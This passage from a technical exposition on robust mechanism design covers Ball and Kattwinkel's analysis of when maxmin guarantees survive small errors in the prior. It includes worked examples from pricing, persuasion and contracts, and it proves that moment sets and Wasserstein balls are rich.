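The theorem also requires every type to have *weaker* types arbitrarily close to it. A weaker type values no allocation more than the original type does, and values strictly less any allocation that the original type values positively. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 9.99 is weaker than one with a valuation of 10. Under these conditions, if a mechanism and a prior π̂ with finitely many atoms form a saddle point at which the principal's payoff is positive, then the mechanism's guarantee is not robust.

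The proof starts from the fact that the mechanism is a best response to π̂. Among the types in the support of π̂ that bring the principal a positive profit, at least one, θ₀, pays the full value of what it receives. If none did, each would keep some surplus, and because there are finitely many of them, there would be a smallest surplus. The principal could raise all their payments by that amount and withdraw every other offer. The profitable types would still accept their own offers. Every other type would accept one of these offers or decline them all, and neither choice would cause a loss if the principal's cost depends only on the allocation. Her profit would rise, so the original mechanism would not have been a best response.

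Now take a type θ₁ that is slightly weaker than θ₀. Then

$$0 = b(q(\theta_0),\theta_0) - t(\theta_0) \;\ge\; b(q(\theta_1),\theta_0) - t(\theta_1) \;\ge\; b(q(\theta_1),\theta_1) - t(\theta_1) \;\ge\; 0.$$

From left to right, the inequalities hold because θ₀ does not prefer the offer meant for θ₁, because θ₁ is weaker, and because θ₁ can refuse the offer. Every expression in the chain must therefore be zero. So the allocation for θ₁ is worth the same to both types, which is possible only if it has no positive value for either. The payment from θ₁ equals that value, so the principal earns nothing from θ₁.

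Moving the atom from θ₀ to θ₁ thus lowers her expected payoff by at least π̂(θ₀) × v(θ₀), however close the two types are. Her expected payoff under π̂ equals the guarantee, because π̂ is the worst prior in the set, so after the move it is below the guarantee by at least that amount.

The seller with two market surveys is an example. Her random price of 6 or 10 guarantees about 4.85, and the worst prior, a mixture of the surveys, has only three atoms. A buyer with a valuation of 6 buys only when the price is 6, so he never gets any surplus. If his valuation is 5.99 instead, he never buys. Her revenue then falls to about 3.36 under the mixture and to 2.08 under survey B.

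### Simple because the worst prior is simple

Maxmin problems often have simple solutions, such as a single posted price, which has encouraged the view that robust mechanisms tend to be simple. Ball and Kattwinkel suggest that the simplicity comes instead from the small number of atoms in the prior. Against a prior with m atoms, the principal never needs a menu of more than m offers, so the mechanism would be just as simple for someone who was certain of that prior and did not care about robustness.

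Moreover, any decision that is optimal against some prior is also maxmin-optimal over a suitable ambiguity set. Let π̂ be any prior and v the payoff function of a best decision against it. The two form a saddle point for every set that contains π̂ and lies inside

$$\{\pi : \mathbb{E}_\pi[v(\theta)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[v(\theta)]\},$$

and for no other set. If the decision is a posted price p that sells half the time under π̂, this largest set contains every prior under which the valuation is at least p with probability at least one half. That is half of the median restriction from the opening example. It therefore says little in favour of a posted price that it is maxmin-optimal over one particular set.

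### A prosecutor and a judge

The theorem requires payments and an agent who can refuse to take part, but guarantees can fail in the same way without either. *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2018) studies a sender who designs a test to influence someone else's decision. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent.

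Suppose the judge and the prosecutor both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.4. The judge may then learn something in private, and the prosecutor knows only that the judge's belief will not fall below 0.2. The state is the judge's belief just before she sees the test result. The ambiguity set contains every prior over beliefs between 0.2 and 1 with mean 0.4, because private information cannot change her belief on average.

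The best test always incriminates a guilty defendant, and incriminates an innocent one with probability 1/4. If the judge's belief was 0.2, an incriminating result raises it to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = \frac12,$$

which is just enough for her to convict. She also convicts if her belief was higher. The probability of a conviction is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 under every prior in the set. (If her belief also could not exceed 0.8, the same test would remain optimal for starting beliefs up to about 0.64.)

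Now let the judge's belief be 0.199 with probability 0.749, and 1 otherwise. The mean is still 0.4, but in the more likely case an incriminating result raises her belief to just under 1/2, so she acquits whatever the result. The probability of a conviction falls from 0.55 to about 0.25.

Hu and Weng noticed the same weakness in the original problem, where the judge has no private information. The best test in that problem leaves a judge with a belief of 0.4 indifferent after an incriminating result, so the slightest private doubt can change her decision. Their ambiguity set protects the prosecutor against that doubt, but the new test leaves a judge with a belief of 0.2 indifferent, which moves the weak point to the edge of the set. For weak private information and most payoffs, Hu and Weng also construct tests that leave the judge with a strict preference and do almost as well as the original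 test.

### Headquarters and a division

Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study how, for example, a firm's headquarters can choose among projects that only a division knows about. In the simplest version, the division proposes one available project, and headquarters approves or rejects it. Headquarters wants to minimise its worst-case *regret*, the gap between its payoff from the best available project and the payoff it expects to get. Suppose every project is worth between 0 and 1 to headquarters and between 1/2 and 1 to the division. The state is the set of available projects, and headquarters takes the worst case over all finite sets of such projects.

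Under the best rule, headquarters approves any project worth at least 2/3 to it. It approves a less valuable project with probability equal to 1/2 divided by the division's payoff, so the division expects exactly 1/2 from proposing it. The division gets at least 1/2 from any project that headquarters is sure to approve, so it is willing to propose one whenever it can.

This rule keeps regret at or below 1/3. If the division proposes a project worth at least 2/3, headquarters misses out on at most 1/3. If every available project is worth less than 2/3, the division is indifferent among them, and Guo and Shmaya assume that it proposes the one headquarters likes best. Headquarters then rejects that project with probability at most 1/2, so its regret is at most ½ × ⅔ = 1/3.

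Ball and Kattwinkel consider a state with two projects. One is worth 1 to headquarters and 1/2 to the division, and the other is worth 0 to headquarters and 1 to the division. The division expects 1/2 from proposing either and proposes the first, so regret is zero. But if the first project is worth only 0.499 to the division, it proposes the second. Headquarters then gets nothing whether it approves or not, and its regret rises to 1, three times the guaranteed maximum. Regret was zero in the original state, so examining only the states with the highest regret would not have revealed the problem.

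Guo and Shmaya show that if headquarters cannot randomise, an optimal rule is to approve exactly the projects worth at least 1/2 to it, which limits regret to 1/2. This simpler rule's guarantee is more robust because the rule does not use the division's payoffs, and small errors in headquarters' payoffs change the limit only slightly. The randomised rule lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/3 only if the lower bound on the division's payoffs is correct.

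### Why linear contracts survive

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who cannot observe an agent's work and so pays him according to his output. Each available action has a cost to the agent and a distribution of output. The principal knows some of these actions, but there may be others. She cannot pay a negative wage. The state is the full set of available actions, and she takes the worst case over all sets that include the known ones.

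Suppose she pays the agent one third of output, and a known action gives him an expected payoff of 400 after costs. He will choose another action only if it gives him at least as much, so his expected wage is at least 400. She keeps twice what she pays him, which guarantees her at least 800. In general, if s is the agent's share and U is his best expected payoff from the known actions, the guarantee is

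$$\frac{1-s}{s} \, U.$$

Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2025), Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues show that the principal can raise the guarantee by drawing her contract at random, but that she should still draw from linear contracts. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a related result by Dütting and colleagues, in which the principal knows moments instead of actions.

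Ball and Kattwinkel show that the guarantee is robust for every positive share. It depends only on the agent's best expected payoff, which changes continuously with the costs and outputs of his actions. If the known action costs him 10 more than the principal thinks, he can still be sure of 390 and she of 780.

Her own payoff is not continuous. Say the known action produces 1,500 on average at a cost of 100, and the agent also has a free action that produces 1,200. Either gives him 400. Carroll assumes that ties go the principal's way, so he takes the known action and she earns 1,000. If the known action costs 101, he switches to the free one and she earns 800. A jump like this would rule out the continuity criteria, but here it cannot take her below the floor that the agent's payoff sets. If the true set of actions is at distance d from the nearest set she allows for, measured by differences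 in output and cost, she loses at most

$$d \times \max\left\{\frac{1}{s},\; \frac{2(1-s)}{s}\right\}$$

relative to the guarantee. For a share of one third the factor is 4. It is higher than the 2 in the cost example because the bound also allows for slightly negative costs and outputs.

This safety comes from the surplus that the contract leaves the agent. In 2025, Durandard, Vaidya and Xu studied a search problem where the best contracts leave him none. The agent pays to open boxes, sees how much output each contains and submits one result. Suppose the principal knows of one box, which costs 100 to open and contains 500 on average. She can guarantee herself the full 400 with a contract that pays nothing until output passes a threshold. But Ball and Kattwinkel point out that the agent is then barely willing to open the box. If it costs 101 and there is no other box, he leaves it shut and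 she gets nothing.

A linear contract can fail in the same way if the agent's share is zero. Suppose the only known action costs the agent nothing and produces 100 on average. He is willing to take it even without a wage, so paying him nothing guarantees 100, and no contract can guarantee more than the known action produces. But if the action costs him a penny and he is free to do nothing, he does nothing under the same contract.

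## Which ambiguity sets protect every guarantee?

A seller who changes her price also changes her payoff function, so she has to check again whether her guarantee is robust. She could skip these checks if she knew that her ambiguity set makes every guarantee robust. Ball and Kattwinkel call a set Π *globally robust* if the guarantee over Π is robust for every bounded payoff function v. Global robustness depends only on the set, so she can establish it before she knows which decisions she will face.

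Nobody can check every bounded payoff function, so Ball and Kattwinkel look for a condition on the set of priors Π. They call Π *rich* if, for every sequence of priors π₁, π₂, … that converges weakly to a prior in the closure of Π, there are priors π′₁, π′₂, … in Π such that the total variation distance between πₙ and π′ₙ tends to zero. In other words, if a prior puts its probability in nearly the same places as a prior in the closure of Π, we can turn it into a member of Π by moving a small amount of probability any distance.

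### Why richness is enough

Every rich set is globally robust, and the proof is short. Let tₙ be the total variation distance between πₙ and π′ₙ, and let V be the largest absolute payoff, sup |v|. Compared with πₙ, the prior π′ₙ has more probability on some states and less on others. The excess and the deficit each add up to tₙ, and each can change the expected payoff by at most Vtₙ. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[v] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'_n}[v] - 2Vt_n \;\ge\; \inf_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - 2Vt_n.$$

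The second inequality holds because π′ₙ is in Π. As n grows, tₙ tends to zero and so does the shortfall. The argument does not require v to be continuous anywhere. If payoffs lie between 0 and V, as revenue does, the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

The bound depends on v only through V, so it holds simultaneously for all decisions with payoffs in the same range. Ball and Kattwinkel call this stronger property *uniform robustness*.

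A set can be globally robust without being rich. Let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let Π be the set of all point masses. The guarantee is the lowest payoff in any state, and no prior gives a lower expected payoff, so Π is globally robust. But Π is not rich, because the uniform distribution between 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/n converges to the point mass at 0.5 as n grows, while its total variation distance from every point mass remains 1.

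### The mean and the median

A prior with half its probability at a valuation of 0 and half at 1 has mean 1/2 and median 1, so it belongs to both the set of priors with mean 1/2 and the set of priors with median 1. Moving the probability at 1 to 0.99 takes the prior out of both sets.

The mean is now 0.495. Moving probability ε from 0.99 to 2 raises it by 1.01ε, so moving 0.00495 restores it to 1/2. If the atom shifts only to 0.999, moving about 0.0005 is enough. The probability moved shrinks to zero with the size of the shift, as richness requires.

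Restoring the median, by contrast, requires moving at least half the probability, however small the slip. Every valuation is now below 1, and a prior with median 1 must have at least half its probability at 1 or above.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that continuous moment sets and Wasserstein neighbourhoods are always rich. Such sets lower the guarantee in advance rather than making any decision perform better at nearby priors. Suppose a decision pays 1 when the state is at most 2 and nothing above that. If a prior has probability 1/4 at 2 and 3/4 at 0, the decision is certain to pay 1, but if the upper atom moves to 2.01, the expected payoff drops to 3/4. For someone who knows only that the mean is 1/2, the guarantee was already 3/4 by Markov's inequality, because her set contains priors with almost a quarter of their probability just above 2.

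### Restrictions with a sharp edge

The October 2024 version of Ball and Kattwinkel's paper lists common ambiguity sets that are not globally robust, including those that restrict a prior's quantiles or its support (roughly, the states that can occur). The table gives pricing examples, including one that restricts the probability of an event and one that restricts both the mean and the support.

| What the seller knows about the valuation | Price | Guarantee | A prior just outside the set | Revenue there |
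|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its median is 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 (probability 0.5) or 9.99 (0.5) | 0 |
| It is at least 10 with probability at least 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0 (0.3) or 9.99 (0.7) | 0 |
| It is never below 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.99 for certain | 0 |
| It is never below 4 and its mean is 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.99 (0.5) or 12.01 (0.5) | 2 |

To see when such restrictions fail, suppose the seller knows that an event A has probability at least a, where a > 0. A bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise therefore guarantees an expected payoff of a. Let x be a boundary state of A, so every neighbourhood of x contains states in A and states outside it. The point mass at x is in the closure of the seller's set, because it is a limit of point masses at states in A. It is also a limit of point masses at states outside A, under which the bet pays nothing.

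So the restriction fails whenever A has a boundary state. If the states form an interval, every event has a boundary state unless it is certain or impossible. But if valuations can only be below 5 or above 6, the event "at least 5.5" has no boundary state, and a restriction on its probability is harmless.

A support restriction is the case a = 1. It fails if the permitted states have a boundary. A median restriction fails if other states come arbitrarily close to the required median.

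Fixing the mean as well does not help if some prior in the set still has an atom at a permitted state that is a limit of forbidden states. The prosecutor's set, in which the judge's belief is at least 0.2 and averages 0.4, fails for this reason.

Some ambiguity sets implicitly restrict the support of the prior. For example, the Wasserstein ball of order infinity with radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10 contains exactly the priors supported on valuations from 9.90 to 10.10.

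Balls in the *Prokhorov metric* also fail to protect every guarantee, even though, as Kuhn and colleagues note, priors converge weakly exactly when their Prokhorov distance tends to zero. For example, the ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10 contains the priors with at least 0.9 of their probability between 9.90 and 10.10. A price of 9.90 guarantees 8.91 over this ball but earns nothing if the valuation is 9.89.

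Intersecting two rich sets can also create an edge. One example is the intersection of the order-1 Wasserstein balls of radius 4 around the point masses at 4 and 12. For a prior in both balls, the average distances from 4 and from 12 are each at most 4, so they sum to at most 8. For any single valuation the two distances sum to at least 8, with equality only between 4 and 12. The intersection therefore consists of the priors on valuations from 4 to 12 with mean 8. A price of 4 again guarantees 4 but earns only 2 under the nearby prior in the last row of the table.

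### Sets that ignore distance

The October 2024 list also includes single priors, total variation balls, relative-entropy (Kullback–Leibler) balls and sets with fixed marginals. These sets restrict the probability of each state or event without using the distances between states.

The failure is easy to see when the centre is a point mass. The total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10 contains every prior that puts probability at least 0.9 on 10. A price of 10 therefore guarantees expected revenue of 9 over the ball, but it earns nothing if the valuation is certain to be 9.99, a case the ball excludes. A relative-entropy ball around the same point mass contains no other prior.

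Choosing a centre without atoms does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the centre is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and v is 0 if the state is rational and 1 otherwise. The expected payoff under the centre is 1, because the rational numbers have probability zero. By moving probability an average distance of 1/(2n), we can turn the centre into a prior with probability 1/n on each of 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. All the states in this prior are rational, so its expected payoff is 0.

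| Ambiguity set around the uniform distribution | Guarantee | Expected payoff at priors arbitrarily close to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The uniform distribution alone | 1 | 0 |
| Relative-entropy ball of any finite radius | 1 | 0 |
| Total variation ball of radius t < 1 | 1 − t | 0 |

The relative-entropy ball gives the same guarantee as the single prior because every prior in it assigns probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the centre. A prior in the total variation ball can assign probability at most t to the rational numbers.

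Ball and Kattwinkel's general construction works for any centre if the state space has no *isolated* states, meaning states with no others arbitrarily close to them. In place of the rational numbers, it then uses a countable collection of states that comes arbitrarily close to every state and has probability zero under the centre.

A single prior fails under the weaker condition that it gives positive probability to non-isolated states. If all its probability is on isolated states, weak convergence implies that the probability of each state converges, so the total variation distance tends to zero.

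Sets with fixed marginals contain all joint distributions of several quantities whose individual distributions are known, like the valuations in Carroll's problem with several goods. For a payoff that depends on only one of the quantities, such a set is no better than a single prior. If a buyer values the first of two goods at 6 or 10 with equal probability, a price of 10 guarantees expected revenue of 5 from that good, however the two valuations are related. But if the higher valuation is really 9.99, the good never sells at that price. The set fails if any of the fixed distributions would fail as a single prior.

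### What a robust guarantee means for choices

The October 2024 version of Ball and Kattwinkel's paper characterises robustness in terms of a decision maker's preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for the maxmin rule. An *act* assigns an outcome, possibly a lottery, to every state. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that an act's guarantee over a closed ambiguity set is robust exactly when the maxmin preferences satisfy an upper semicontinuity condition at that act.

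The guarantee over a closed set is robust exactly when it stays the same after we lower the payoff v at each jump to the lowest value v approaches there. For example, this changes a bet that pays 1 if the valuation is at least 10 into one that pays 1 only if the valuation exceeds 10. If someone knows that the median is 10, the first bet guarantees her an expected payoff of 1/2 and the second guarantees nothing, so her guarantee for the first is not robust. If she instead knows that the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is at most 2, both bets guarantee 1/2 by Cantelli's inequality, so her guarantee for the first is robust.

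Global robustness involves all acts, and for this Ball and Kattwinkel use *Γ-convergence*, the standard notion of convergence for minimisation problems. Payoff functions v₁, v₂, … Γ-converge to v if, for every state θ,

- lim inf vₙ(θₙ) ≥ v(θ) for every sequence of states θₙ that converges to θ, and
- vₙ(θₙ) → v(θ) for at least one such sequence.

The Γ-limit v(θ) is the lowest payoff that the sequence can approach near θ. For example, take a sequence in which the nth bet pays 1 if the valuation is at least 10 − 1/n, and 0 otherwise. Every bet pays 1 at a valuation of exactly 10, but the nth bet pays 0 at 10 − 2/n, which approaches 10 as n grows. The Γ-limit therefore pays 1 only if the valuation exceeds 10.

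Ball and Kattwinkel assume that the decision maker's utility from an outcome does not depend on the state. They prove that an ambiguity set is then globally robust and *tight* exactly when preferences satisfy a tightness axiom and continuity axioms based on this convergence. Tight means that, for every ε > 0, some compact set of states has probability at least 1 − ε under every prior in the ambiguity set. For the stronger property of uniform robustness, one of the axioms says that if every act in a bounded sequence is at least as good as an act h, then so is the sequence's Γ-limit. The decision maker who knows that the median is 10 violates this axiom because she prefers every bet in the sequence to a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.4, but prefers the lottery to the bets' Γ-limit.

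A drawback of these axioms, according to an appendix to the same version, is that they are incompatible with Kenneth Arrow's axiom of *monotone continuity*. Under Arrow's axiom, changing an act on a sequence of events that shrinks to nothing eventually stops mattering. Take a bet that pays 1 unless the valuation lies strictly between 10 − 1/n and 10. No valuation lies in all of these intervals, so under Arrow's axiom the bet is almost as good as a sure payment of 1 when n is large. For someone who knows only that the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is at most 2, the bet's guarantee is 1/2 for every n, since almost half the probability may lie just below 10. Whether this is too cautious depends on whether she can rule out such a concentration of buyers in so narrow a range.

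The abstract of Ball and Kattwinkel's May 2026 revision no longer mentions the axioms, but still includes the claim that a structural property of some common sets makes every guarantee robust. Ball (2026) lists the paper as conditionally accepted at the *American Economic Review*.

### A different question about the same small errors

Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, also considers weakly small errors in a prior, but lets the decision maker adjust to them. His decision maker has one prior P and chooses from a menu F of acts. The decision problem is robust if, for every sequence of priors Pₙ that converges weakly to P,

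$$\sup_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[u(f)] \;\to\; \max_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

The best act may be different under each prior, and only the value of the menu has to be continuous. If the seller's menu contains all posted prices and the valuation is 9.99 instead of 10, the value of the menu drops by just one cent, because she can charge 9.99. Ball and Kattwinkel's seller has already committed herself to a price of 10 and gets nothing. (Stanca's main results assume acts that vary continuously with the state, which rules out posted prices, but the comparison shows the difference.)

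Under Stanca's assumptions, the value of a menu cannot jump down, because the act that is best under P remains available and its expected utility changes only slightly. The value can still jump up if the menu contains acts that do much better under the perturbed priors. Stanca counts this as a failure of robustness, while Ball and Kattwinkel are concerned only with losses. Stanca proves that upward jumps cannot happen if the menu is compact.

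He also characterises robustness in terms of choices. It is easier to change the acts on offer slightly than to change someone's prior slightly. We can replace an act's outcome with a constant on some event, so that the new act's expected utility matches the original act's under Pₙ. The decision problem is robust exactly when near-optimal choices from these modified menus can converge to an optimal choice from the original menu.

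A menu can therefore be robust in Stanca's sense even when the act chosen from it is not robust in Ball and Kattwinkel's sense. Stanca's notion suits a seller who will learn the correct prior before she sets her price, but someone who must commit before learning the prior needs Ball and Kattwinkel's notion.

### How much depends on the choice of states

All these results depend on which states the model treats as close. If valuations come in whole cents, every state is isolated, so every ambiguity set is rich, even the set of priors with median 10. Passing the test in a discrete model is therefore not reassuring.

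Whether an ambiguity set passes also depends on the boundary of the state space Θ. Suppose again that the valuation is never below 4 and has mean 8. This set of priors fails if Θ contains all non-negative valuations. If Θ starts at 4, the same priors form a continuous moment set and pass, because Θ no longer contains valuations just below 4, such as 3.99. For the answer to be meaningful, Θ must include every state that the seller cannot confidently tell apart from the permitted ones.

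More complicated states, such as the sets of projects available to a division, may have several reasonable notions of closeness. Some conclusions do not depend on which one is used. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that the search contract of Durandard, Vaidya and Xu is fragile under any notion that treats a box as close to an otherwise identical one that costs slightly more to open. Changing the units of a valuation, or taking its logarithm when it is positive, also makes no difference, because the same sequences still converge.

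Passing the test also does not make a guarantee worth having. The set of all priors is globally robust because no priors lie outside it, but it guarantees nothing to a seller who cannot rule out a valuation of zero. A larger set is not always safer, either. If the seller allows the median to be anything from 9 to 11 instead of exactly 10, she can charge 9 and guarantee 4.50, but she may still earn nothing if the median is 8.99, just outside the larger set.

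Global robustness neither implies compactness nor follows from it. Kuhn and colleagues use the weak topology to show that a worst prior exists if the ambiguity set is weakly compact and the expected cost is weakly upper semicontinuous. A set that contains a single prior is compact but usually not globally robust. The set of priors on non-negative valuations with mean 1 is globally robust but not compact. It contains the priors that put probability 1/n on n and the rest on 0, and these converge to the point mass at 0, which has mean 0 and is therefore outside the set.

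### Fragile sets that are safe for pricing

Global robustness covers every bounded payoff function, including one that depends on whether a valuation is rational. No seller faces such a payoff, so an ambiguity set that is not globally robust may still be good enough for her.

Ball and Kattwinkel show that this is so for any closed set of *absolutely continuous* priors, meaning priors that have a density. In any selling rule that a buyer answers in his own interest, a higher valuation never lowers the probability q(θ) that he gets the good. A function that never decreases has at most countably many jumps. The buyer's expected surplus U(θ) is convex and therefore continuous at every positive valuation. The seller's revenue is

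$$\theta\, q(\theta) - U(\theta),$$

so it is continuous except at countably many valuations. These have probability zero under every prior with a density, and the guarantee is therefore robust. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the argument to several goods and to a seller who minimises regret.

For example, suppose the seller is confident that the density of valuations never exceeds 0.2 per dollar. At a price of $2.50, the buyer refuses with probability at most 0.5, so the seller is guaranteed an expected revenue of $1.25. If all valuations are one cent lower than under some prior in her set, the probability of refusal rises by at most 0.002, and she still expects at least $1.245. Yet this set is not globally robust, since the guarantee for a payoff that is 0 at rational valuations and 1 elsewhere would again drop from 1 to 0.

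Similarly, a relative-entropy ball around a normal or uniform distribution is closed and contains only priors with densities, so it protects the revenue from every posted price. A ball centred on a sales record does not give this protection. If half the recorded valuations are 6 and half are 10, the ball contains only priors that put all their weight on those two values. When the ball is small, a price of 10 guarantees revenue of almost 5, but the seller earns nothing if the valuations recorded as 10 were really 9.99.

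## Why do continuous moment sets and Wasserstein neighbourhoods pass the test?

To show that a set is rich, we have to turn any prior just outside it into a member by changing a small share of its probability. Ball and Kattwinkel do this by mixing the outside prior, with weight 1 − α, and a second prior, with weight α, chosen so that the mixture is in the set. Mixing changes the probability of any event by at most α, so they only need to find a suitable second prior and show that α shrinks to zero as the outside prior approaches the set.

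### Room around the permitted expectations

For a moment set, the second prior has to correct the expectation of g, so we need to know which expectations a prior can attain. Let g have m components. The expectation of g is an average of the values g(θ), so the attainable expectations are exactly the points in the convex hull of these values. As with worst-case priors, a prior with m + 1 atoms is enough to attain each point.

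M(g, Y) is a continuous moment set if g is continuous and there is a δ > 0 such that every point within δ of an attainable expectation in Y is also attainable. (If the components of g always move together, as θ and 2θ do, only the directions in which expectations can vary count.)

Continuity of g alone is not enough. Suppose a seller requires the expectation of (θ − 10)² to be at most 0. The function is continuous, but only the point mass at 10 satisfies the requirement, and a single prior is fragile. A bet that pays 1 if the valuation is exactly 10 guarantees 1 over this set but pays nothing if the valuation is 10.01. The condition on δ excludes this case because an expected square cannot be negative, so 0 is at the edge of the attainable values.

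### Bringing a prior back into a moment set

Let x be the expectation of g under a prior π just outside the set, and let y be a nearby permitted expectation. The second prior, ζ, has to err in the opposite direction, so we go from y directly away from x by the distance δ:

$$z = y + \delta\,\frac{y-x}{\|y-x\|}.$$

This point is attainable, so some prior ζ with at most m + 1 atoms has expectation z. The mixture (1 − α)π + αζ then has expectation exactly y if

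$$\alpha = \frac{\|y-x\|}{\delta + \|y-x\|}.$$

The weights balance as on a seesaw, where a small weight far from the pivot offsets a large one close to it. If g is bounded and continuous, x approaches a permitted expectation as π approaches the set in the weak topology, so α tends to zero.

For example, a prior with half its probability at 6 and half at 10 has mean 8 and variance 4. Moving the upper atom to 9.99 lowers the mean to 7.995 and the expected squared deviation from 8 to about 3.98. With g(θ) = (θ − 8, (θ − 8)²), the required expectation is (0, 4), and the error has length 0.021. The expectation of the square is never less than the square of the expectation, so the attainable points lie on or above a parabola, which is about 1.94 from (0, 4). Taking δ = 1.9 gives α ≈ 0.011. Giving 1.1 per cent of the weight to a prior with half its probability at 6.09 and half at 10.83 restores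 the mean to 8 and the variance to 4.

The size of α depends on how we write the constraints. With g(θ) = (θ, θ²), the same set requires an expectation of (8, 68), which is only about 0.25 from the edge. The formula then gives an α of about 0.29 for the same slip. A large α from the formula may therefore just mean that a better g is available.

In other cases, no choice of g helps. Suppose the seller knows that the root-mean-square deviation from 10 is exactly σ, and the prior puts half its probability at 10 − σ and half at 10 + σ. Now move both atoms one cent farther from 10. Here δ = σ², because the nearest edge is at zero.

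| σ | Required expectation of (θ − 10)² | Expectation after the one-cent shift | Correction α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0201 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0121 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 100% |

No smaller correction is enough, because every part of the shifted prior that stays in place is too far from 10. Some payoffs fall by the full amount, such as a bet that pays 1 if the valuation is less than σ + 0.01 away from 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, the bet's guarantee is 1 − σ²/(σ + 0.01)², which is the α in the table. After the shift, the bet pays nothing.

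All the sets with σ > 0 pass the test, because α tends to zero as the shift does. But to keep α below 5 per cent, the shift must be smaller than about 2.6 per cent of σ, which is 2.6 cents when σ is 1 and only 0.026 cents when σ is 0.01.

### Constraints that touch the edge

Many moment sets in use put only an upper limit on the variance. They contain point masses, whose variance of zero is at the edge, so no single δ works for all permitted expectations. Ball and Kattwinkel show that such sets can still pass, provided that one permitted expectation y₀ is away from the edge and Y contains the segment from y₀ to each of its other points. They choose z at distance δ from y₀ instead of from y, so the mixture has expectation (1 − α)y + αy₀. This differs from y but is permitted because it lies on the segment.

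If Y is convex, a single permitted expectation away from the edge is enough to pass the test. Delage and Ye's set therefore passes when the states are unrestricted and the estimated covariance matrix has full rank. Kuhn and colleagues use nearly the same condition to prove that the worst case equals its dual. The set with mean 100 and variance 0, for which the dual ceiling was too high, also fails this test.

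Y does not have to be convex if all its points are at least some fixed distance from the edge of the set of achievable moments. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, the mean can be anything in an interval and the variance is exactly σ². The permitted pairs of mean and expected square form a piece of a parabola, which is not a convex set, but they all meet this distance condition.

A similar condition appears in operations research, where people approximate an ambiguity set by allowing only a finite list of states. Lei and Mehrotra (2024), in *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models*, use a result of Liu, Pichler and Xu on the error this causes. Let β be the farthest that any state lies from its nearest state on the list. On a bounded state space, the Hausdorff distance between the original moment set and its approximation is at most

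$$\left(1 + \frac{C}{a}\right)\beta,$$

where C depends on the size of the state space and on how steep the moment functions are. The slack a measures how far some member's expectation is from violating the constraints. Suppose a shop knows that mean demand is within 3 of 100 and that the variance is at most 1.21 × 900. The slack is then 3. If the shop narrows the range for the mean to 0.3 on either side, C/a becomes ten times as large.

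Lei and Mehrotra's slack lies inside the permitted range, while Ball and Kattwinkel's δ lies inside the attainable range. Requiring the mean to be exactly 8 therefore leaves no slack but still satisfies Ball and Kattwinkel's condition.

### Rare, enormous states

When valuations have no upper limit, the mean and the expected square are unbounded, so a prior can be weakly close to the set while its expectation is far from any permitted one. Suppose valuations cannot be negative and the seller knows that their mean is 10. A prior that puts probability 0.999 on 10.01 and 0.001 on a million has a mean of about 1,010. Here δ is 10, the distance from the required mean to zero, so the formula gives an α of 99 per cent.

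Almost all of that correction is unnecessary, because one atom with a probability of 0.1 per cent causes most of the error in the mean. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore correct the prior in two steps. They first take a member of the set close to the outside prior and copy its probabilities wherever g is very large. In the example, this member is the point mass at 10, so the atom at a million disappears and all the probability is at 10.01. They then mix in a valuation of zero with weight 0.1 per cent, which restores the mean. The two steps together change about 0.2 per cent of the probability.

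The first step works in general because a weakly convergent sequence of priors is tight, so for any ε > 0 some compact set holds all but a share ε of the probability under every prior in the sequence. Copying the probabilities far outside this set therefore changes at most ε of the total. After this step, the two expectations differ only on states where the continuous function g is bounded, so their difference tends to zero.

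### Mixing in the centre

The order-1 Wasserstein ball is an intersection of infinitely many moment sets. Since even two rich sets can have a fragile intersection, the ball needs its own proof. For a ball of radius r > 0, the second prior is always the centre π̂. Suppose an outside prior π is within distance s of some member of the ball. For any α,

$$W\big((1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\hat\pi,\; \hat\pi\big) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,W(\pi,\hat\pi) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)(r+s).$$

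The first inequality uses the convexity of the Wasserstein distance. To turn the mixture into π̂, we can carry out the cheapest plan for the share 1 − α and leave the share α where it is, so the average distance moved falls in proportion. The second inequality is the triangle inequality: the route from π to the member and on to the centre is at most s + r long. The right side equals r when

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{r+s}.$$

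Ball and Kattwinkel use the slightly larger weight s/r. Both weights tend to zero as s does. For example, a prior with half its probability at 8 and half at 10 lies on the boundary of the ball of radius 1 around the point mass at 10. If the lower atom moves to 7.98, the distance becomes 1.01, and mixing in the point mass at 10 with a weight of 1 per cent brings the prior back into the ball.

On a bounded state space, s tends to zero whenever the outside prior approaches the ball weakly. On an unbounded state space, a tiny probability can lie so far away that s stays large. The copying step used for unbounded moments also removes this problem, after replacing g with the distance from a fixed state.

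To bring a prior back into the neighbourhood of a set C of priors, we mix in a member of C near that prior. C does not have to be convex. In the example of the two market surveys, C can contain just survey A and survey B. If a prior is slightly too far from both, we mix in a small amount of the nearer one.

### Higher orders, and where mixing stops working

For the Wasserstein distance W_p of a finite order p, Lei and Mehrotra state the corresponding property for the p-th power, which is convex under mixing. Mixing in the centre therefore gives

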